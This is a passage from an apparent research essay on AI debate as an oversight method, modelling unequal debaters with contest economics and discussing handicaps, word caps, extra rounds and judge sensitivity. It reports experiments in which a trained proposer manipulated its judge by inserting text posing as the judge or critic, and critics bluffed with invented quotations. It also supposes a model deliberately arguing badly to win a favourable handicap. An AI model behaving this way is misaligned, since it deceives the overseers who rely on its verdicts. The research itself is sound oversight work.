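Learning would slow down rather than stop, because an occasional win still stands out against seven losses. More attempts would help, but the debater would need many of them. A debater that wins 2% of the time needs about 35 attempts for an even chance of at least one win. It needs about 200 to make losing every attempt as unlikely as it is for a debater that wins 40% of the time and makes eight attempts.

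A more detailed reward would take fewer resources. If the judge reports the probability that each side is right, the honest side earns a higher reward for an argument that raises its probability from 3% to 6%, even though it still loses. This only works if small changes in the judge's estimate reflect better arguments and not noise.

Developers could also train a weak honest debater against less capable liars first. Developers of game-playing systems often do something similar, having a player practise against earlier versions of its opponent so that it has a better chance of winning some games. The debater would still have to beat the strongest liar eventually, since that is the opponent it would face in use.

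Another possibility, suggested by Bilen and Matros's model, is to give the weaker side a larger reward for winning. Chess already does this by giving players more rating points for beating stronger opponents. In the model, if winning is worth more than three times as much to the underdog as to the favourite, the underdog tries harder as the favourite gets stronger, up to a point, but the underdog's chance of winning still falls. A larger reward would also have no effect on a debater that loses all eight attempts, because it would never receive the reward.

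There is little evidence from debate training on whether any of this happens. The self-play training by Arnesen and colleagues cannot show what happens to a side that is far behind. One side can dominate even when both use the same model, as the critic did in the 2026 mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues. But the critic's high win rate does not show whether the losing side had stopped learning. To find out, researchers would need to record how often all attempts at a question received the same reward, and check whether the weaker side improved more slowly as that share rose.

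## Handicaps and head starts

If training cannot close the gap between two debaters, whoever runs the debate can tilt the rules in favour of the weaker one. A handicap multiplies a side's effort by a weight, so the weaker side's arguments might count one and a half times as much. A head start gives a side a fixed credit before the debate begins. Yu combines the two in one formula. A side that puts in effort x gets a score of b + ax^r, where a is the weight and b is the credit, and its chance of winning is its share of the total score. Only the ratio of the two sides' weights matters, so tripling the weaker side's weight has the same effect as dividing the stronger side's by three.

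A judge sees the arguments but not the effort behind them, so in practice the organiser would have to adjust the verdict. If the judge gives the weaker side's answer a 40% chance of being correct, the odds are 2 to 3, and multiplying them by a weight of 1.5 makes them even. A weight of w is worth 400·log₁₀ w Elo points, or about 70 here.

### Why effort is the wrong target

Suppose that the organiser knows which side is honest and puts a weight w on its arguments. The weight multiplies the honest side's odds just as the truth advantage does, so the earlier solution becomes

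p = wθ / (wθ + k^r)

Each side still spends r·p(1−p)·V, which is highest when p is one half. An organiser who wants the most argument should therefore set w = k^r/θ.

In the running example, with θ = 2, k = 3 and r = 1, that weight is 1.5. It raises the honest side's chance of winning from 40% to 50%, and each side's spending from 24% to 25% of V. But an organiser who only wants effort would also remove the advantage of being right. If the debaters are equally strong, the same rule gives w = 0.5, which discounts the honest side's arguments by half and lowers its chance of winning from 67% to 50%.

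Most research on optimal handicaps aims to maximize total effort. Franke, Kanzow and colleagues (2013), in *Effort maximization in asymmetric contest games with heterogeneous contestants*, derived the weights that do this. In a 2010 preprint, *Leveling the Lobbying Process*, the same economists showed that with two contestants these weights remove all of the inequality, so each wins half the time. With more than two, some inequality remains. In one of their examples, four contestants have costs of 1, 2, 2 and 4 per unit of effort. The best weights cut the strongest contestant's chance of winning from 60% to 39%. The weakest, who would otherwise stay out, now takes part and wins about 6% of the time. Total effort rises by 13%.

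An organiser who can set weights and credits freely might not want a contest. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, Nti showed in 2004 that the most effective rule shuts out the weaker player and gives the stronger one a negative credit so large that it has to spend the full value of the prize to win. In AI oversight, this would turn the debate into a consultancy, with the stronger AI arguing at length and no opponent to answer it. Chowdhury and colleagues also mention organisers with other goals, such as an employer who wants the best candidate to get the job. But the best candidate corresponds to the stronger debater, which may not be the honest one.

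Making w as large as possible would let the honest side win almost always, with hardly any argument from either side. But the organiser would have to know beforehand which side is honest, and would then not need a debate.

### Why a head start may achieve nothing

A credit works differently because a side can use it in place of its own effort. Suppose r = 1 and the honest side starts with a credit of h.

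1. The honest side's total score is s = h + θx, the liar's is y, and the honest side wins with probability s/(s + y).
2. One more unit of score raises the honest side's chance by about y/(s + y)². For the liar, one more unit is worth s/(s + y)².
3. That unit costs the honest side k/θ and costs the liar 1. Each side adds effort until the gain, multiplied by V, equals the cost. Dividing one condition by the other gives y/s = k/θ.
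4. The honest side's chance of winning is therefore θ/(θ + k), exactly as it was without the credit.

If the honest side is given a credit toward its score, it argues less by the amount the credit is worth. For this reason, Chowdhury and colleagues report, organisers who want to maximise effort never use credits in a raffle-like contest. In the running example, the honest side's total score is 0.16V, and any credit smaller than that leaves its chance of winning at 40%. A larger credit raises that chance, but the honest side then stops arguing altogether, and the judge hears only the dishonest side.

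Credits do increase total effort in an all-pay auction, where the higher score always wins. But a credit for the weaker side is equivalent to the winning margin in the previous section, so a moderate one leaves that side's chance of winning unchanged. A weight works better. In the earlier example, where the prize is worth 1 to one side and 0.5 to the other, doubling the weaker side's weight raises its chance of winning from 25% to 50% and total effort from 0.375 to 0.75.

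These results depend on debaters reducing their effort when less will do. The credit would help if the debaters were language models that always used their whole token budget. If both sides in the running example kept their effort fixed, a credit of 0.08V would be enough to raise the honest side from 40% to 50%.

### Head starts in professional darts

Professional darts players don't seem to ease off either. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (Brox and Goller, 2024) studied 4,776 professional matches played between 2010 and 2020. In each round, called a leg, players take turns throwing three darts and race to score exactly 501 points. The player who starts a leg never gets fewer darts than the opponent and sometimes gets more. Players alternate starts, but the maximum number of legs is odd, so whoever starts the first leg has an advantage over the whole match.

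The stronger player won 66.5% of all matches. When the weaker player started, the stronger player's chance of winning was about 7 percentage points lower. Calculated from the published averages, this head start is equivalent to roughly 60 Elo points.

Part of that effect is mechanical, since extra darts help anyone. Brox and Goller therefore looked at players' scores on the first nine darts of each leg, when both players are trying to score as much as possible and neither can interfere with the other. Weaker players averaged about 98 points per three darts, and about 0.7 points more when they had the head start. Stronger players' scores did not clearly change. The improvement is small, but about as large as the drop in weaker players' scores when the ability gap widens by one standard deviation.

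Each player throws one dart at the centre of the board, and the closer one starts, so the head start isn't random. Brox and Goller adjusted for ability, world ranking, experience and each player's general tendencies. But a player in unusually good form that day is more likely both to win this throw and to play well afterwards, so some of the apparent benefit of the head start could be due to good form.

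The paper's conclusion that a head start matters more when the players are further apart fits the scoring figures but not the match results. The stronger player's chance of winning fell by 8 percentage points in the most even third of matches, 10 in the middle third and only 4.5 in the most uneven third. The contest formula predicts a smaller effect in very uneven matches, just as it does for a better lawyer in a clear-cut case. A credit of a given size would therefore help least when the honest debater is far behind.

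Outside debate, head starts have changed who wins without changing how well people perform. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a Brazilian public university that added 30 points to the admission scores of applicants from public high schools. Many more of them got in, but their test performance did not improve significantly. A head start with the same effect would be enough for debate if the extra winners were honest, but the organiser cannot give it only to honest debaters.

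### When nobody knows which side is honest

The rules of a debate cannot depend on which side is honest, because that is what the judge is trying to find out. Handicaps and limits on words or computation are both ways to make a debate more even, but they have to be based on something visible, such as which model is arguing, which role it has or how much computation it uses.

Suppose that the organiser assigns sides at random, so that each model is equally likely to be honest. Write K for k^r, the factor by which the strength gap multiplies the stronger side's odds. The honest side's odds are θ/K when it is the weaker model and θK when it is the stronger one. Its average chance of winning is

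½ · [θ/(θ + K) + θK/(θK + 1)]

which simplifies to

½ + (θ² − 1) / (2[θ² + 1 + θ(K + 1/K)])

If θ is greater than 1, the fraction is positive, and it is largest when K + 1/K is smallest. Since K + 1/K equals 2 + (K − 1)²/K, its smallest value is 2, at K = 1. Average accuracy is therefore highest when there is no strength gap, and it falls towards 50% as the gap grows. With θ = 2:

| Strength gap, k^r | Honest side wins when weaker | Honest side wins when stronger | Average |
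| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 40% | 86% | 63% |
| 9 | 18% | 95% | 56% |

When the honest side is already the favourite, extra strength helps it less than the same advantage for its opponent hurts it. In the second row, the honest side gains 19 points when it is the stronger debater and loses 27 when its opponent is.

The best handicap under random assignment therefore multiplies the weaker model's odds by k^r, whichever side it is arguing. This removes the strength gap without changing the truth advantage. Self-play does the same without a handicap, because two copies of one model with equal budgets have no strength gap to estimate or correct.

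An imperfect handicap still helps. If the organiser gets the weight wrong by a factor of two in either direction, average accuracy is 65% instead of 67%. For the match between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo in the 2023 tournament, the earlier estimate of a 330-point gap implies a weight of about 6.7 on GPT-3.5-Turbo's side. In the model, that weight would raise average accuracy from 64% to 75.6%, the same as when two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debate each other.

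The real improvement would probably be smaller. A weight corrects the judge's tendency to favour the better debater, but it cannot supply a quotation that the weaker model failed to find. If weaker models also gain less from being right, as the tournament suggested, θ is lower in a mixed debate than in self-play between two copies of the stronger model, and weighting cannot raise it. A developer who can trust two copies of the stronger model not to cooperate has good reason to use them rather than an unequal pair with a handicap.

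The proof also requires θ to be greater than 1. When obfuscated arguments reduce θ below 1, the result reverses and accuracy is lowest when the debaters are equally strong. With θ = 0.5, the judge picks the right answer 33% of the time when the debaters are equal and 37% of the time when the gap is k^r = 3. Accuracy stays below 50% however unequal the debaters are.

Random assignment also makes organisers who want effort and organisers who want accuracy more likely to agree on how to match debaters. By a similar calculation, equal strength produces the most effort as well as the most accuracy if θ is below about 3.7. Above that, debates between equals are so one-sided that an organiser who wants effort would mismatch the debaters. With r = 1 and θ = 8, the rough estimate from the 2018 experiment with digits, making one debater eight times as strong as the other raises average effort by a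 third but lowers accuracy from 89% to 74%.

If the organiser doesn't know which model is stronger, it could set the weights from past results, as in golf. But this gives players a reason to lose early. In a two-round contest that Chowdhury and colleagues discuss, favouring the loser of the first round reduces both players' effort in that round. When the players' abilities are similar, favouring the first-round winner maximises effort. A language model that knew about the handicap and cared about later debates could argue badly while its rating was being set. A developer could avoid this by estimating the gap in ability from debates that the model has no reason to think will affect its handicap.

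### When the stronger model is always the suspect

A developer using an older, trusted model to check a new one doesn't want to assign sides at random. The new model proposes an answer and the older model argues against it. The older model is on the honest side only when the new model is wrong, so whenever it argues for the truth, its opponent is the stronger debater.

A weight on the older model's side now catches more lies, but it also leads the judge to reject more true answers. The table uses θ = 2 and k^r = 3, and assumes that the new model is wrong on 100 questions out of 1,000:

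| Weight on the older model | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted, out of 100 | Right answers rejected, out of 900 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 14% | 60 | 129 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 20% | 50 | 180 |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 33 | 300 |
| 9 | 86% | 60% | 14 | 540 |

Moving from no handicap to a weight of 3 catches 27 more lies but also rejects 171 more correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a rejection. If a person then checks the question, each false alarm takes some time, whereas an accepted lie might put a security flaw into a company's software.

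Let R be the total cost of accepting every wrong answer divided by the total cost of rejecting every right one. If the new model is wrong 10% of the time and accepting a lie is nine times as costly as rejecting a true answer, R is 1. Minimising the expected cost gives a best weight of

w = k^r · (θ√R − 1) / (θ − √R)

When R = 1, the fraction equals 1 and the best weight is k^r, the same as with random sides. In the example, a weight of 9 is best if accepting a lie is about 18 times as bad as rejecting a true answer.

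The formula only works when R lies between 1/θ² and θ². Outside that range, no weight does better than ignoring the debate. With θ = 2 and 10% of answers wrong, the developer should reject everything if missing a lie is more than 36 times as bad as a false alarm, and accept everything if it is less than 2.25 times as bad. The strength gap doesn't affect these limits, because the weight can cancel it. Only a larger truth advantage widens the range in which the debate's verdict is useful on its own, so a handicap cannot make a weak test good enough for high stakes.

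### The burden of proof as a handicap

Courts already handicap parties according to their role. In most civil cases the plaintiff has to prove the claim, and the defendant wins if neither side is convincing. The rule applies before anyone knows who is right, which makes it a useful precedent for debate.

Bernardo, Talley and Welch (2000), in *A Theory of Legal Presumptions*, model a presumption as a number that sets how a court weighs the two sides' evidence, much like the weight w. Unlike the table above, their model includes the rule's effect on how people behave before the dispute. An agent works either diligently or carelessly and may later be sued over it. A strong presumption in favour of the defendant prevents lawsuits altogether but encourages careless work. A strong presumption in favour of the plaintiff does the opposite. Under a moderate presumption, careless work and lawsuits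 both happen some of the time.

The best presumption in their model may be strong or moderate, depending on how much careful work matters to society, how much it costs to sue, and how much more easily a diligent agent can mount a defence than a careless one. This last factor is close to the truth advantage. In AI debate, the agent would be the model that proposes an answer, and the lawsuit would be a challenge from the critic. If the judge gives the proposer too much benefit of the doubt, challenges are not worth making and the proposer can get away with careless answers.

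A heavy burden on the proposer can also weaken its incentive to answer correctly, at least when a critic challenges every answer. In the table, with no handicap, the judge accepts 86% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so being right raises the proposer's chance of acceptance by 26 points. The difference grows to 33 points with a weight of 3, but falls back to 26 with a weight of 9 because the judge then rejects most right answers too. If developers train the proposer on these verdicts, its incentive to find the correct answer is strongest at the weight that cancels the strength gap.

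A result from the economics of law supports a similar conclusion. *Preponderance of Evidence* shows that the usual standard in civil cases, under which the more probable account wins, gives people the greatest possible incentive to avoid causing harm when combined with ordinary rules on admissible evidence. This holds even when the two sides have unequal access to evidence and may distort it.

Hay and Spier (1997) give another reason to place the burden of proof on one side, which is the expense of presenting and processing information in court. By that reasoning, the stronger debater should usually carry the burden, since it can produce an equally good argument with less computation. This would put the burden on a new model facing an older critic.

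But the stronger model does not always have the easier role. In early runs of the 2026 mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic had the easier role, and putting the burden of proof on the proposer would have made that imbalance worse. Before deciding which side should bear the burden, a developer could run debates on questions with known answers and measure how often the judge accepts wrong solutions and rejects right ones. Those error rates would show the combined effect of the models and their roles, which the handicap has to correct.

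## Limits on words, rounds and computing power

To set a handicap, an organiser has to estimate which debater is stronger and by how much. A cap on the words, rounds or computing power a side may use doesn't require that estimate, because both sides face the same limit and it restricts whichever would have exceeded it. Most debates already have some kind of cap. Whether a cap helps a weaker honest side depends on what makes its opponent stronger.

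### Cheaper argument or better argument

In the running example (θ = 2, k = 3, r = 1), each side spends 0.24V. The liar gets 0.24V units of argument for this, but the honest side gets only 0.08V because it spends three times as much per unit. Suppose the organiser limits each side to m units of argument, where m is less than 0.24V.

1. The liar would like to produce more than m units, so it produces exactly m.
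2. The honest side adds argument until another unit would cost as much as it brings in. If it produces x units, this happens when (θx + m)² = θmV/k.
3. Its chance of winning, θx/(θx + m), is then 1 − √(km/(θV)).
4. Once m is as low as θV/(k(θ + 1)²), the honest side reaches the cap too. Both sides produce m units, and the honest side wins with probability θ/(θ + 1).

| Cap, as a share of V | Liar's argument | Honest side's argument | Honest side's chance of winning |
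| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.24 | 0.080 | 40% |
| 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 50% |
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.081 | 58% |
| 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 67% |

The honest side argues about as much as before, and its chances improve because the liar argues less. The formula in the last row contains neither k nor the judge's decisiveness, r. The honest side wins as often as it would against an equally strong opponent, and the organiser does not need to know how strong the liar is.

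This works because the liar's advantage was producing argument with less effort, and the cap counted units of argument. A real limit counts words. If the liar's advantage is instead fitting three times as much argument into each word, both sides can write 150 words and the liar still makes three times as good a case. The honest side's chance stays at θ/(θ + k^r), or 40%. When the advantage comes from both sources, a word limit removes only the advantage in effort. For example, if the liar needs half the effort to write each word and fits one and a half times as much argument into it, a tight cap raises the honest side's chance to 57%.

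An equal cap on computing power does not help either, since equal token budgets leave the strength gap unchanged. The exception is when the dishonest debater would otherwise have had the larger budget.

Language models seem to differ more in the quality of their words than in the computing power they need to produce them. In the 2023 tournament, Khan and colleagues rejected any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150, so the gap of about 330 Elo points between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo arose even with a word limit. The limit did not count discarded drafts, so a debater could write sixteen drafts of an argument and submit one. A cap on drafts would have removed that advantage, but not the difference between the models. If extra drafts kept helping GPT-3.5-Turbo at the same rate, it would need roughly a hundred times as many to make up 330 points. The real number is probably higher,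 since the gains tend to level off.

A cap can also reduce the truth advantage, because asserting that a proof is correct takes one sentence, while showing which step fails may take a page. Suppose a cap removes the strength gap but lowers the truth advantage from θ to θ′. The honest side's odds change from θ/k^r to θ′, so the cap still helps if θ/θ′ is less than k^r. In the example, θ could fall from 2 to 1 and the honest side's chance would still rise from 40% to 50%. If the debaters are equally strong, the cap has no gap to remove, so any loss of truth advantage makes the verdict less accurate. The same is true if the liar's advantage is arguing better per word, which a cap does not remove.

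### When the higher score always wins

A cap has a more abrupt effect in an all-pay auction. Che and Gale showed this for limits on political donations in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), which modelled two lobbyists competing for a favour in such an auction.

In the earlier example, the prize is worth 1 to the stronger side and 0.5 to the weaker one. Without a cap on each side's spending, the weaker side wins 25% of the time and total spending averages 0.375. A cap between 0.25 and 0.5 changes neither figure. If the cap is below 0.25, both sides do best to spend the full amount allowed. The stronger side can no longer outspend its opponent, so each has an even chance of winning a prize worth more than twice what it spends. A cap of 0.24 therefore raises total spending to 0.48, but a cap below about 0.19 reduces it to less than 0.375.

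Che and Gale regard this as a warning, because more money goes into lobbying and the favour more often goes to the lobbyist who values it less. In a debate with a weaker honest side, both effects are welcome, because the judge hears more argument and the honest side wins more often. But an organiser who doesn't know the debaters' strengths in advance shouldn't count on more argument. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* shows that a lower cap always reduces expected spending when averaged over the sides' possible stakes.

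Che and Gale's politician has no opinion on the matter, so their model has no truth advantage. Pastine and Pastine (2009), in *Politician preferences, law-abiding lobbyists and caps on political contributions*, add a politician who already prefers one side's policy, which gives that side a head start. Applied to debate, their formulas give the following results if being right is worth a head start of 0.2 to the weaker, honest side:

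| Cap | Liar stays out | Honest side wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | never | 25% |
| Just under 0.7 | almost never | 55% |
| 0.5 | 40% of the time | 79% |
| 0.3 | 80% of the time | 95% |
| Below 0.2 | always | always |

The liar can always spend enough to overcome the honest side's head start unless there is a cap on spending. A cap lets the honest side guarantee a win by spending 0.2 less than the limit, so its chances jump as soon as the cap takes effect. If the cap is smaller than the head start, the liar cannot win, so neither side spends anything.

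In Pastine and Pastine's model, the head start is the politician's own preference, and a tighter cap makes him more likely to do what he would have done without any lobbying. The equivalent in a debate is the judge's first impression, and if that is wrong, a tighter cap can help the liar. If the judge leans towards the liar's answer by the same 0.2, the honest side wins 21% of the time without a cap, 5% with a cap of 0.3 and never with a cap below 0.2.

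Suppose the judge's first impression is right 60% of the time, as unaided human judges were in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Tightening the cap then raises the weaker honest side's overall chance of winning from 23% to at most 60%, the judge's accuracy without a debate. A very tight cap therefore protects the judge from a stronger liar mainly by preventing the debate from having any influence. A cap can do more than that only if the head start comes from the evidence, for example when one short quotation is enough to show that the honest side is right.

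Campaign spending offers some evidence on which kind of advantage matters more in practice. In *Money and Politics*, Avis, Ferraz and colleagues studied a Brazilian reform that limited spending in mayoral elections. Stricter limits attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made sitting mayors less likely to win re-election. If the mayors' main advantage had been that voters already favoured them, Pastine and Pastine's model suggests that a cap should have helped them. Their advantage seems to have depended more on money.

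### Caps that a debater can get around

*Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment* (Kaplan and Wettstein, 2006) argues that most caps are soft, meaning that people can exceed them by paying a penalty or by spending less efficiently. In one of its examples, the winning candidate's party in the 1999 Israeli elections paid a $3.2 million fine for breaking campaign finance rules. In another, the University of Oregon, which had to follow strict rules on recruiting athletes, spent $3 million on a football locker room.

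They show that a soft cap doesn't change either lobbyist's chance of winning in Che and Gale's model, where both face the same costs and differ only in how much they value the prize. The cap makes high bids more expensive for both, but each can still decide how much to spend in total, penalties included, and the one who spends more still makes the higher bid. Visible bids fall, but total costs stay the same. In the example, the weaker side still wins 25% of the time.

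The reply by Che and Gale (2006), in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Reply*, considers lobbyists with different costs, which is closer to a debate with a strength gap. The effect then depends on the penalty:

- A fine that the lobbyists pay in the same way as their bids has no effect, because the stronger one also finds it cheaper to pay.
- A penalty that costs both the same reduces the stronger side's relative advantage. Suppose that winning is worth 1 to both sides, a unit of argument costs one side 1 and the other 2, and each unit above 0.25 carries a penalty of 2. By Che and Gale's formulas, the weaker side's chance of winning rises from 25% to 34%.
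- A cap on money can make both sides rely more on effort, which hurts the side that was better at raising money.

Ivan and Tuvana Pastine combined a soft cap with a politician who has a preference, and found that the cap then always affects the outcome. If the penalty is too small to stop all contributions, money has the least influence with a moderate cap and the most with no cap.

An organiser who runs both models can enforce a strict cap by stopping each one after a set number of tokens, though this can cut off an argument mid-sentence. The cap also restricts only what the organiser counts. A debater with a word limit can still reason for longer in private, discard more drafts or write more forcefully. If opposing parties run their own systems, it may be impossible to count the private reasoning.

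### Judges that prefer longer arguments

The simplest reason for a word limit is that AI judges tend to favour longer arguments. Khan and colleagues noticed this when they had debaters revise their drafts. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also longer, so the researchers could not tell whether the arguments had improved.

Khan and colleagues then held a small tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each argued with targets of 100, 200 and 300 words, making six entrants. GPT-4-Turbo judged their debates on 291 questions. Entrants with higher targets had higher ratings. They attribute this to AI judges' bias towards longer arguments, even those of lower quality. But each rating combines an entrant's honest and dishonest debates, so the ratings don't show whether the honest or the dishonest side gained more from the extra words.

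Length seems to have made less difference to human judges. In one of the trials that Khan and colleagues ran before their main experiment, some arguments had 80 to 110 words and others had 300 to 350. Across all the trials, which also varied the models and instructions, people's accuracy with debate stayed between 86% and 92%. Nine of the 16 judges who answered a questionnaire said longer arguments were easier to judge.

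When two copies of a model have the same role, both can write at greater length, so the bias toward longer arguments largely cancels out. This bias becomes a problem when one side can exploit it more than the other, as happened when researchers trained a critic against a judge.

### Word limits in debate training

The 2026 mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues are the best evidence on what a word limit does during training. The problems resembled those of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The researchers trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both proposer and critic, but did not train the weaker judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The debater started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it.

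The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. Critiques had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and a critic that went over it lost reward in proportion to the excess. The solution and both players' private reasoning had no word limit.

In a debate with one solution and one critique, the limit therefore applied only to the critic, which makes it more like a handicap on one role than a cap on both sides. The critic already had an advantage because, as Kenton and colleagues explain in their summary of the work, it can tailor its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write something that will survive any attack. In the early runs without word limits, the critic came to win on almost all prompts, and the accuracy of the proposer's solutions collapsed.

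With limits in place, debate did better than training against the judge alone. The table gives the highest accuracy that the proposer reached on problems it had not trained on:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic, under a word limit | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The improvement is only two percentage points, and it comes from four training runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but note that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

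They consider it more important that accuracy levelled off with a critic instead of declining. Without one, accuracy peaked and then fell as the proposer learned to manipulate the judge. The proposer began inserting comments written as if by the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions did this by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. On tasks without known answers, a developer could not tell when accuracy had peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy steady has value beyond the two-point gain.

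The critic did not become honest. It often pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems, which seldom won it a majority of the votes. It conceded often at first but rarely by the end, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, because the reward favoured attacking them. Kenton and colleagues accept this because they would keep only the proposer's first answer when deploying the model. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts.

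In another experiment, the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to a similar peak. The researchers suggest that it was easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer. This result indirectly supports Irving and colleagues' conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie, although instructing a model to lie is a milder test than using one that has learned to deceive.

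In a preliminary finding by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a fixed, off-the-shelf critic did no better than training against the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment found that a critic with no optimisation did about as well as an optimised one, but its proposer only chose the best of up to twenty solutions. Reinforcement learning puts far more pressure on the judge and critic, and a fixed critic cannot adapt to the proposer's new tricks. A developer who uses an older, trusted model as the critic during training would face the same problem, and a word limit would make it worse by restricting the side that is falling behind.

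Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar study from the same year, in which Wells and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model on easier mathematics problems and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues think the limit was meant to weaken the model, which could already solve most of the problems. The proposer's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable. A limit on reasoning makes it harder for a critic to find real errors but doesn't stop it from bluffing, whereas a limit on visible words restricts bluffing without hindering the search for errors. That may explain the different results, but the studies also used different models, judges and problems.

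### What the limits cost

Kenton and colleagues do not present word limits as a satisfactory solution. They think that, with current models and protocols, a critic trained without restrictions will by default learn to manipulate the judge. But a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error clearly enough for a weaker judge to follow. The judge would then accept flawed solutions that a longer critique could have exposed. In the contest model, such a cap lowers the truth advantage along with the critic's power to mislead.

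The published results cannot show how much the word limits hindered critics. Kenton and colleagues pooled the runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words because accuracy and training followed a similar course in all of them. If critics had often needed more than 50 words to explain an error, the runs with higher limits should have done better, unless the extra room for manipulation cancelled the benefit. There were signs of manipulation at 150 words, where the critic used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The experiments also don't establish how far above 150 words the limit could go before training failed.

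Short critiques may work unusually well in competition mathematics, because a critic can often identify the one step that goes wrong and the judge can check it. In a long research argument, an honest critic might have to explain several experiments and how they relate. A limit that keeps debate stable on one kind of task could leave the honest side too little room to make its case on another, so developers would have to set the limit separately for each.

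### Extra rounds

An extra round gives both sides more words and the chance to answer each other. Khan and colleagues used three rounds for most of their experiments, with both debaters writing at the same time in each round. They chose three so that a debater could criticise its opponent in the second round and defend itself in the third.

In debates of up to six rounds, AI judges were most accurate after only one or two. GPT-4-Turbo remained about as accurate in longer debates, but weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. Khan and colleagues suggest that the liar became more persuasive as the debate went on, and that the honest side could have prevented this by choosing better quotations. However, when GPT-4-Turbo rated individual arguments, it rated the honest side's more highly in later rounds and the liar's less highly. A longer debate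 may therefore help the honest side if the judge is capable, but hurt it if the judge loses track. Human judges had only three-round debates, and 44% of those who answered the questionnaire would have liked more rounds.

Kenton and colleagues found the opposite pattern with a weak judge. They turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its answer to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve a problem by itself. During training, the judge's verdicts deteriorated quickly without a critic, more slowly with one, and least when the proposer could also reply to the critique. Training with the weakened judge and a reply produced a proposer almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critique alone. With the normal judge, adding the reply made no difference.

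The transcripts show why a reply helped. Against the weakened judge, the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. The judge was easily swayed until the proposer could answer. The proposer's replies were also poorly argued, with capital letters and accusations against the critic, but the judge began to look at the mathematical details again.

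The two sets of results are compatible if the effect of a round depends on how much it adds to the debate. In the mathematics debates, the reply was the proposer's first chance to correct false claims about its solution. In Khan and colleagues' longer debates, both sides had already had a chance to respond, and the honest debater often repeated earlier quotations. A weaker honest side would probably run out of new evidence sooner, while a stronger liar could keep finding plausible things to say. When debaters are unequal, it therefore seems better to let the honest side answer each new claim, but to end the debate once that side has nothing new to add.

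## How the judge's rule decides the outcome

Handicaps, caps and extra rounds change what the judge sees. The outcome also depends on how the judge decides from the arguments, which the organiser can partly control. The organiser can ask a noisy AI judge the same question nine times and take the majority answer, or tell the judge to be suspicious when a debater offers no evidence. Whether such a rule helps depends on which debater is stronger and why.

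### When a sharper judge helps

To see what a sharper judge does, put the truth advantage and the strength gap on a logarithmic scale, with a = ln θ and b = r·ln k. One unit on this scale is about 174 Elo points. A judge with sensitivity s multiplies both a and b by s, so it responds more strongly to the truth and to skill alike. If the organiser assigns sides at random, the honest side is the weaker debater half the time, and average accuracy is

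½ · [σ(s(a − b)) + σ(s(a + b))]

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. The table sets a to 1 and compares a small strength gap with a large one:

| Sensitivity, s | Average accuracy, b = 0.5 | Average accuracy, b = 2 | Honest side wins when weaker, b = 2 | Honest side wins when stronger, b = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 56% | 56% | 44% | 68% |
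| 0.83 | 69% | 61% | 30% | 92% |
| 2 | 84% | 56% | 12% | almost 100% |
| 4 | 94% | 51% | 2% | almost 100% |

When the truth advantage a is larger than the strength gap b, the honest side is always more likely to win, and a sharper judge can bring accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%. When b is larger, an extremely sharp judge always picks the stronger debater, who is honest only half the time. Accuracy therefore rises to a peak as the judge gets sharper, then falls back towards 50%. For a = 1 and b = 2, the peak is 61%, at a sharpness of s ≈ 0.83. The height of the peak depends only on the ratio of b to a. It is 65% when b is 1.5 times a, and 57.5% when b is three times a.

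The earlier estimates for GPT-3.5-Turbo against GPT-4-Turbo put a at about 1.1 and b at about 1.9. The judge's sensitivity in that match was already slightly above the best level, and changing it would have raised average accuracy by at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

Majority voting is a simple way to sharpen a judge. In the running example (θ = 2, k = 3, r = 1), a single vote favours the honest side 40% of the time when it is weaker and 86% when it is stronger, an average of 63%. If the votes are independent, taking the majority of three votes raises the average to 65%, but taking the majority of nine votes brings it back to 63%. With nine votes, the honest side wins only 27% of the time when it is weaker. If a developer's suspect model is always the stronger debater, adding votes therefore lets more lies through.

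Making a judge better informed is different from making it sharper. For example, a judge that runs a program to see whether it works responds more to the truth but no more to the debaters' skill, which raises a relative to b.

### Accuracy in the economists' sense

Economists have also looked for the best value of r, which they sometimes call the accuracy of a contest, but they mean accuracy in rewarding effort. *Punishment and Accuracy Level in Contests* (Wang, 2010) opens with the example of table tennis, which China had been dominating when the sport's international federation shortened games from 21 points to 11 in 2001. Wang argues that less accurate scoring gives other teams more reason to try, which in turn makes the Chinese team work harder.

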